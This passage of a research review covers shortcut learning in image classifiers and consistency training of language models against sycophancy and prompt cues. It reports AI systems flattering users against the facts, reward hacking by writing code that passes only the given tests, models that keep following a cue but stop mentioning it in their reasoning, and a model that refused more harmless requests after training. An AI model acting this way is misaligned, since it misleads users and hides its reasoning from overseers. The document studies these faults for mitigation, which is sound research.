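A harder test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on data like the training data and 0% in the worst group. When the edits covered all four cues, accuracy in the worst group rose to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When the edits covered a cue that had been right but left a wrong one uncovered, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the direction the rule predicts.

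Groups in which only covered cues are wrong were predicted not to change when the edits covered another cue, but they lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to animals that are hard to recognise, which the network had been classifying correctly from the remaining cues. The table of odds leaves this out because it assumes that the core feature is right.

Methods that use group labels did poorly in this test. GroupDRO reached 34.4% accuracy in the worst group and deep feature reweighting 43.6%. All four cues are wrong in about one picture in 160,000, and there were only 8,000 training pictures, so the training set probably contained no example of the worst group. Each added cue doubles the number of groups, and the rarest end up with no pictures to reweight, though edits can still produce them.

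Alavi then added four more cues but trained the network to ignore only the first four. In groups where only new cues were wrong, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. Eleven of the 15 groups got significantly worse and none got better, so training the network to ignore the first four cues did not make it ignore the new ones.

### Edits that change the correct label

More coverage usually means more automatic editing, and an automatic edit can go wrong. If an editor replaces a gull with a sparrow and the picture keeps the label "waterbird", the edit teaches the network to ignore the bird. Another program, the *validator*, is supposed to reject such edits. Let δ be the share of accepted edits that have changed the core feature in this way, and p the probability that the core feature agrees with the label in the original data. After editing, that probability is p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. In the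 logistic model, every group stays right as long as

δ < (p − q) / (2p − 1), where q = R / (1 + R)

and R is the product of the odds of the uncovered cues. The core feature must still be worth more than those cues after the bad edits have weakened it. With p = 0.75 and a remaining cue worth 2 to 1, the limit is 1/6. With no cue remaining, R is 1 and the limit is 1/2. Covering more cues therefore also makes training more tolerant of bad edits.

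In the two-cue Waterbirds data, with only the background covered, a 5% rate of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that the network would tolerate up to 10%. That prediction assumed equally common classes, but only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, which favours the answer "landbird". After seeing the failure, Alavi derived a corrected formula, which gives a limit of 3% with only the background covered and 21% with both cues covered. Both limits match the data, but they would be stronger evidence if the correction had come first. In the test with cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear threshold.

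If an uncovered cue, such as a watermark, matches the label in every training example, even one bad edit can make a classifier rely on that cue entirely. The edited picture shows the wrong bird for its label, but its watermark still matches. The watermark is then the only feature that fits every training example, and under mild conditions the maximum-margin classifier uses nothing else. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A single genuine example with a misleading watermark would have prevented this in the limit.

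Consistency training makes bad edits more harmful because it penalises the network for responding differently to the gull and the sparrow. When 10% of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the consistency penalty and 96.9% with training on the edited pictures alone.

### Finding the cues one at a time

Editing one cue at a time and counting how often the network changes its answer can miss cues that support the same answer. In the table of odds, a picture in which everything agrees has odds of 108. Reversing A lowers them to 1.33 and reversing B lowers them to 6.75, so neither edit alone changes the answer, although reversing both would. The test can still work if some pictures already have one misleading cue, but it finds nothing if the cues match the label in every picture.

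In the experiment with eight cues, counting changed answers detected none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring the shift in the network's log-odds detected all eight in every run. A test for whether a shortcut is gone should therefore measure the network's confidence as well as its answers, or reverse several cues together.

Alavi's method, PEEL, uses this measurement in a loop:

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
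2. Apply each to held-out pictures and let the validator reject the bad ones.
3. Keep the edits that move the log-odds significantly more than harmless edits do, such as flipping the picture.
4. Check a sample of the accepted edits, and drop any kind that too often changes the correct label.
5. Retrain the network on edited pictures, and repeat until no new edit passes.

With exact edits for both cues, PEEL reached 98.2% accuracy in the worst group on two-cue Waterbirds, the same as full coverage. Without step 4, it reached only 85.6%. PEEL checks 50 edits of each kind. Even if all 50 are good, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. An error rate that high is safe when both cues are covered, but when only the background is covered, the limit is 3%, and it would take about 100 faultless edits to show that the rate is below that.

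The choice of harmless edits also matters. When a version of PEEL used slight blurring and brightness changes as the comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, falsely passed the test. Using such placebos as the comparison removed these false alarms.

### When a model makes the edits

This version of PEEL also proposes the edits itself. It compares pictures that are difficult for the network with pictures the network classifies confidently, and uses language models to suggest how the settings of the two groups differ. The table shows worst-group accuracy when PEEL chose from exact edits built for the benchmark, and when an image generator made the edits. For comparison, the last column shows deep feature reweighting, which needs group labels.

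| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cue Waterbirds | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |

Generated edits helped on the first three datasets but did far worse than exact ones. The cause was rarely damage to the object. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, so the real coverage was much lower than the list of edits suggests. On CelebA, where the cue is gender, generated edits didn't help. Some other methods that need no group labels did better than them. ShortcutProbe, which retrains the last layer using only class labels on held-out data, reached 88.5% on UrbanCars and 82.4% on CelebA.

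Results on UrbanCars also depend on how researchers implement a method. Deep feature reweighting with labels for both cues had a combined gap of 45.2 points in the experiments by Li and colleagues and 3.6 points in Alavi's.

### What removing a cue can cost

In the odds model, the cues add information that the core feature lacks, so removing them lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing spurious features can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly.

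Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some α. There is a single training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training finds the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, because the example gives no information about z₂. With the cue, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Since s contains αz₂, this model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so removing the cue increases the error if α is between 0 and 4, and reduces it if α is negative.

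Which of these happens depends on directions in the data that the training set doesn't cover. Khani and Liang prove that the relationship between cue and label is not enough to predict the outcome, since removing the cue can raise or lower the error even when the two are independent in both training and test data.

They also analyse two cues. Suppose a third core feature z₃ also has a true weight of 2, and the cues are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. For a training example with z₁ = 1 and the other core features at zero, the model splits the total weight of 2 equally among z₁, s₁ and s₂, giving each 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1. The effective weight on z₂ then moves from −2 to −3, further from its true value, while the effective weight on z₃ improves from −2 to 0.

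This mechanism differs from Alavi's. In the odds model, the remaining cue keeps the same weight and a group suffers only because it has lost the support of the other cue, whereas in this example the model relies more on the remaining cue. The wider gaps on UrbanCars could come from either mechanism, so they don't prove that reliance on the second cue increased. To find out, one would have to change that cue in individual pictures and compare how far the model's log-odds move before and after the training.

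Khani and Liang found a small effect of the second kind in real data. They trained networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to recognise lipstick, with labels for earrings and hair colour as extra inputs. They then set the earrings label to whichever value gave the worse result for each photograph. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points when the network also received hair colour and by 16.8 points when it did not.

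Removing the earrings label lowered average accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy within groups changed much more. It rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment removed only an easy source of the cue. In a separate test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between networks with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew, as expected if the cause is missing data.

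### Methods meant to avoid the trade-off

Khani and Liang recover most of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They train a model that uses the cue, use it to label 50,000 more examples, and then train a second model without the cue on both the real and the generated labels. In the linear case, the second model learns from the extra data how the cue depends on the core features, and it makes the same predictions as the first. On CelebA, the second model averaged 83.2%, close to the first model's 83.5%, and scored 58.7% on people with earrings and no lipstick. Under the theory, it should have copied the first model's weakness in this group, so the theory does not fully explain the good result there.

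*MiMu*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), needs neither cue labels nor edits. It works with transformers, which use *attention* weights to set how much each word or image patch contributes. It trains a first network with an added penalty on confident mistakes. A second network learns from the correct labels and the first network's outputs, with 10–20% of its attention positions hidden at random, which should keep it from depending on a few words or patches. Another penalty keeps the second network's attention similar to the first's at the remaining positions.

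On ImageNet pictures with added watermarks, the method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.2% in tests with random backgrounds, and from 73.6% to 80.4% in tests with random watermarks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. In language inference, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed within about a point of what ordinary training achieved.

The trade-off returned in a task where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Ordinary models tend to classify two questions as equivalent whenever they share most of their words. On PAWS, a test set of such pairs, MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 85.2% to 69.8%. The average of the two rose by eight points, so the model improved overall, but part of the gain on pairs with different meanings came from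 classifying more pairs as different.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose a way to handle all the cues together when each one is labelled in the training data. They train a small network to recognise each cue and add its features to those of the main network. They then remove the added features and fine-tune the main network with a penalty on how strongly the loss changes as its features move in each cue's direction. They report gains in worst-group accuracy of up to 8%. They also describe the result as provable invariance, but the penalty limits only the effect of small changes in the features, and replacing a whole background changes them a lot.

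## Training language models to ignore cues in the prompt

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the product of −8 and −4. The options are −4 (A), 4 (B), 32 (C) and −32 (D). Before the question, the user writes, "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" A language model that would otherwise have answered C may answer B.

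*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated views even when they are wrong. *Cue following* is the broader tendency to give the answer that some text in the prompt points to, even though that text is not valid evidence for it. The cue may be an opinion, an irrelevant fact about one option, or a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. It may also be a black square that marks the right option in every worked example but a wrong option in the actual question.

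A user's opinion is easier to edit than the background of a photograph, because one can delete the sentence that states it. But water in the background doesn't help identify a bird that is already in view, whereas a user's opinion is sometimes right when the model is wrong. Consistency training teaches the model to respond the same way with and without the opinion, so it treats the opinion as if it were never informative.

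### Matching the words of the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, known as BCT:

1. Give the model a question without a cue and record its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it gets the prompt with the cue.

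The loss is −log π(y | x̃), where y is the recorded response, x̃ is the prompt with the cue, and π(y | x̃) is the probability the model gives that response. This is a form of the general consistency loss in which one of the two outputs stays fixed. Training doesn't require correct answers because the model generates its own targets. The cue is right at the rate of chance, about a quarter of the time with four options. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, and training only on wrong cues could teach a model to avoid whatever the user suggests.

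One study trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user. It measured cue following as the rate at which the model picked a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it, minus the rate without the cue. On new questions, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Across eight kinds of cue absent from the training data, the average fell from 43 points to 27. For a control model trained on its own responses to prompts without cues, the figures fell only to 16 and 38 points, so most of the improvement came from the cues in the training prompts.

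The training transferred unevenly across cues. Cue following fell from 36 points to 10 when the prompt contained an example with a wrong answer, but only from 67 to 59 when it contained an argument for a wrong option. It hardly changed, from 51 to 49, when the cue was the order of two answers. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder to ignore because it involves no particular piece of text.

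### Matching what happens inside the model

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply the same idea to the model's internal features. A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token it keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that list. Activation consistency training (ACT) pushes these numbers towards the values they have without the cue:

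L = average over t and l of ‖h_{t,l}(x̃; θ) − h_{t,l}(x; θ₀)‖²

Here h_{t,l} is the residual stream at token t after layer l, x is the prompt without the cue, θ are the weights being trained, and θ₀ are the fixed original weights. Training on every token made the model unstable, so ACT uses only the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end. This stretch includes the whole multiplication question and its options if the opinion comes before them, but little more than the formatting that ends every prompt if the opinion comes last.

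Before training, the researchers used *activation patching* to test whether matching these activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt without a cue, saved its residual stream, and copied the saved values into a run on the same prompt with the cue. Patching all layers at all prompt tokens raised the share of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to 65%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, less than half the improvement from patching all layers and tokens.

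They then compared ACT with BCT on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models of various sizes and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training questions came from three collections of science and reasoning problems, and the test questions came from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. On the two 27-billion-parameter models, BCT raised accuracy by about two standard errors. Fine-tuning on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than BCT, which supports using the model's own current responses as targets. Both methods also made models better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but BCT made Gemini refuse more harmless requests as well.

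A third method acts on the attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced attention consistency training (AttCT). It lines up the text that the two prompts share and minimises

L = average over l, h and t of JSD(A_{t,l,h}(x), A_{t,l,h}(x̃))

where A_{t,l,h} is the set of weights that head h in layer l uses at token t. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are and is zero only when they are identical. On average over five models, AttCT reduced cue following to 2% of its original level on held-out sycophancy data, well below what BCT achieved.

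Both papers concluded that BCT works differently from ACT inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the residual streams for the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and AttCT share a pathway through the residual stream, while BCT changes the residual stream in a different direction.

### Matching how often the model follows the cue

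BCT also trains the model not to mention the cue, because the target response comes from a prompt that had none. The model might keep following the user's opinion but stop saying so, which would make the problem harder to notice in its written reasoning. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this obfuscation and proposes an alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

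For each question, RMCT samples 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let p be the share of responses with the cue that give the cued answer, and p_ref the share without it. A response to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if it gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not gets +0.14. Training therefore lowers the share until it reaches 5%, where all the rewards are zero. If it fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, so the model does not learn to avoid the cued answer. The reward ignores the reasoning, which leaves the model free to mention the opinion.

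Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B with arguments for wrong options as the cue, then tested them on very hard questions with six kinds of cue. BCT reduced cue following more than RMCT did on the trained cue. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only RMCT lowered GPT OSS's average cue following. When adding a cue switched the answer to the cued option, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. RMCT caused no significant drop in mentions for any new kind of cue, although it did for GPT OSS on the trained cue.

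Some of these switches may have happened by chance, since the models answered at most about a quarter of the questions correctly and their answers vary from sample to sample. If training removes real cases of cue following, chance switches make up more of the remainder, and mentions of the cue would become rarer because the cue didn't cause those switches. But this can't easily explain the results for GPT OSS, where BCT reduced mentions of new kinds of cue without reducing how often the model followed them. RMCT needs far more computation per question than BCT. It sampled over 16,000 responses to 64 training questions, while BCT used one response to each of 2,048 questions.

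### The four methods on the same data

Each of these papers used its own data and tests. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The training cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question, and it was correct for 239 of the questions. The models answered with a single letter, without written reasoning. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true.

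The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong option that the cue pointed to, among questions it answered correctly without a cue. "New cues" is the average over five kinds of cue that were not in the training data.

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
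| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, but they had much less effect on new kinds of cue, and BCT had none on Llama. Part of RMCT's lead on Gemma came from a preference for the answer D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and this preference made it appear to resist cues that pointed to other letters. Once the researchers allowed for this, RMCT and BCT did about equally well on new cues on Gemma, while RMCT kept a clear lead on Llama.

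On Gemma, much of BCT's effect did not depend on the cue in its training prompts. Training on the same responses without any cue reduced following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. On Llama, the same control increased cue following.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

The earlier tests used only cues that pointed to wrong answers, so they could not show what happens when the user is right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training, and added a cue that pointed either to the correct answer or to another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer.

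| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

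Correct and wrong cues lost about the same influence. Gemma with RMCT is a partial exception, because it rarely followed cues after training but favoured correct ones more than before when it did. The original models followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones on these questions, so training reduced their reliance on cues in general rather than removing an ability to recognise good ones.

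Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users are right. Llama answered about 55% of the questions correctly without a cue. When cues came before the options, ACT made Llama follow wrong cues on those questions about 32 points less often, and correct cues on the other questions 48 points less often. If users are equally likely to be right on both kinds of question, the training raises accuracy only when fewer than about 45% of their suggestions are correct. A test with only wrong cues would show a gain regardless of how often users are right.

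This result follows from the objectives, because a model minimises each of the four losses by ignoring the cue, whether or not the cue is right. A correct cue can help only if the model would otherwise be wrong, and in those cases the BCT target is the model's own wrong answer. Among the 239 training questions with a correct cue, the target contradicted the cue 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. In the rest, the target agreed with the cue, but the model would have given that answer anyway.

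### Targets that take the cue into account

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing its targets. In one version, Bayes-BCT, they treated the cue as evidence that is right with probability r. They multiplied the model's original probability for the cued answer by r and its probability for each other answer by (1 − r)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. They then rescaled the results to sum to 1 and drew the target from them. With r = 0.8 and four options, a cued answer's probability rises from 10% to 57%.

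The other version, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct labels. It keeps the model's answer as the target if that answer is right, replaces a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue is right, and drops all other questions.

Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT made the models selective by the researchers' standard, which required correct cues to lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. On Gemma, averaged over four cue positions, BCT reduced how often the model followed correct cues by 38 points and wrong cues by 30. The drops were 28 and 19 points for Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8, and 24 and 23 for gold-gated BCT. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues.

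This is not surprising for Bayes-BCT, which treats every cue as equally trustworthy and so teaches the model to trust all of them moderately. Gold-gated BCT rewards selectivity, but the model still has to recognise which suggestions are right, and it gets little help with that on questions it can't answer itself. Gemma trained with gold-gated BCT showed a small sign of progress. When the cue came before the options, it followed 21% of correct cues and 11% of wrong ones on the same questions, compared with 61% and 58% before training.

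Gupta and colleagues point to a different approach by Qian Wang and others, who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to prompts whose cues were right half the time. The models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right.

### The position of the cue

In training, the cue always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues moved it to three other places in the prompt and measured how much of the original cue-following each method removed. A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

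| Model and method | Before the question (trained) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
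| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Moving the user's opinion from the start of the prompt to the end would undo most of the training's effect, except in Llama trained with RMCT. Gemma trained with RMCT also seems less affected, but this is again mostly due to its preference for D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's cue following when the opinion came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

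Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The difference is therefore not explained by the greater influence that cues near the end of the prompt had on the original model. The wording of a cue mattered much less than its position. For cues before the options, most methods worked about as well on new wordings as on familiar ones.

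As with edits to photographs, training has to vary whatever the model should ignore. Placing BCT's training cues at all four positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, made the training work on cues at the end of the prompt too. On Llama, however, it also halved the training's effect on cues before the question.

Training can also reduce cue following at new positions without varying where the training cues appear. Standard BCT, as Gupta and colleagues ran it, trains the model to predict the text of the prompt as well as the response, and the prompt accounts for most of the loss. They tried a version on Gemma that trained only on the response, left out the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times as high. This version removed 85% of cue following when the cue was at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue had come first. Correct cues still lost slightly more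 influence than wrong ones.

### The same heads carry the remaining errors

In both Gemma and Llama, a few attention heads carry information from the cue to the answer, and they already do so after pretraining. Some attend to the letter the cue points to, and others pass the cue's effect on to the answer. Gupta and colleagues used seven of these heads in Gemma and three in Llama to test whether consistency training had removed the mechanism or only weakened its effect.

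Where cues still caused errors after training, they patched these heads with the heads' values from the prompt without the cue. This corrected 84–91% of the errors in Gemma and 60–81% in Llama, depending on the method, compared with 82% and 65% in the original models. Patching randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the errors left after training involved new kinds of cue, but patching corrected a similarly high share of the smaller number caused by the trained cue. Training therefore seems to leave the mechanism intact, much as retraining a network's last layer leaves information about the background in its features.

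To locate the training's effect, the researchers copied the attention weights of a trained model into the original one, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. BCT gave a similar result on Gemma, but on Llama the later layers reproduced a quarter of its improvement, more than the researchers had predicted. They could not run this test on RMCT, which also changes other weights.

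This makes the methods look more alike than they did in the earlier comparisons, although those did not examine the same heads. Most likely, all four methods weaken these heads' effect on the answer, and ACT and AttCT do so partly by reducing the signal that reaches the heads.

An intact mechanism might also make the training easy to undo. Cue following rose in every trained model after 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, but it also rose in the original models. After subtracting that increase, the researchers found no clear relapse.

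### When the model is already sycophantic

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this assumption may not hold. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, producing 108 *model organisms*, which are models built to have a fault so that researchers can study it. The faults included sycophancy and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the given tests.

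They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. ACT lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points on average and BCT by 48.5 points, but they raised sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points, respectively. ACT reliably increased sycophancy, doing so in 90% of its runs. BCT increased it in 65% of 20 runs, which could be chance. The other five methods train a model on responses it has written and, in most cases, selected or revised itself. They also tended to reduce reward hacking and increase sycophancy.

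Africa and Mani explain the contrast by how stable each fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as repeating a question or guessing the test cases, so pressure to be consistent disrupts it. Sycophantic responses follow one template of praise and agreement, so the same pressure reinforces them. The responses of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to varied prompts.

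Africa and Mani also found that much of the drop in reward hacking comes from a shift in the training data. Training a model on its own most likely responses, with no selection, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. They conclude that selecting or scoring responses increases sycophancy. This can't explain the increase under BCT and ACT, which don't select responses. For those methods, they suggest that the models were already so sycophantic that it showed even in their responses to clean prompts.

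That explanation needs more evidence. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so it is unclear what a sycophantic response to it would be. The risk also seems smaller for models with ordinary instruction training. Across the methods they compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama, which had only been pretrained before the fault was added, and did not change on average in the instruction-tuned versions. This fits the good results that Irpan and colleagues got with ordinary models.

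### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. They say that ordinary training misses some faults because it judges each response by itself. A response that agrees with the user may look reasonable until one sees that the model gives a different answer to a user with a different opinion. They propose scoring groups of responses together. For sycophancy, the model answers two prompts that differ only in the user's stated preference, and the pair of responses scores 0 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Checking whether two answers agree is often easier than knowing which is right.

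They accept that a model could satisfy such a rule with useless answers, like ones too cautious to contradict each other, so they recommend combining the rule with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific responses. They also acknowledge that consistency can make a model too rigid where context should matter, and cite the increase in sycophancy that Africa and Mani found.

Rewarding correct answers could address part of the problem that Gupta and colleagues found, because a model would then lose reward for ignoring a user who is right. The sycophancy rule cannot do this alone, since it gives a full score to two identical wrong answers. The framework by Pres and colleagues also allows rules that specify how the answer should change when the prompt changes. Such a rule could allow a good argument, but not a bare opinion, to change the answer, though someone would have to specify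 which changes in a prompt are evidence and which are only cues.
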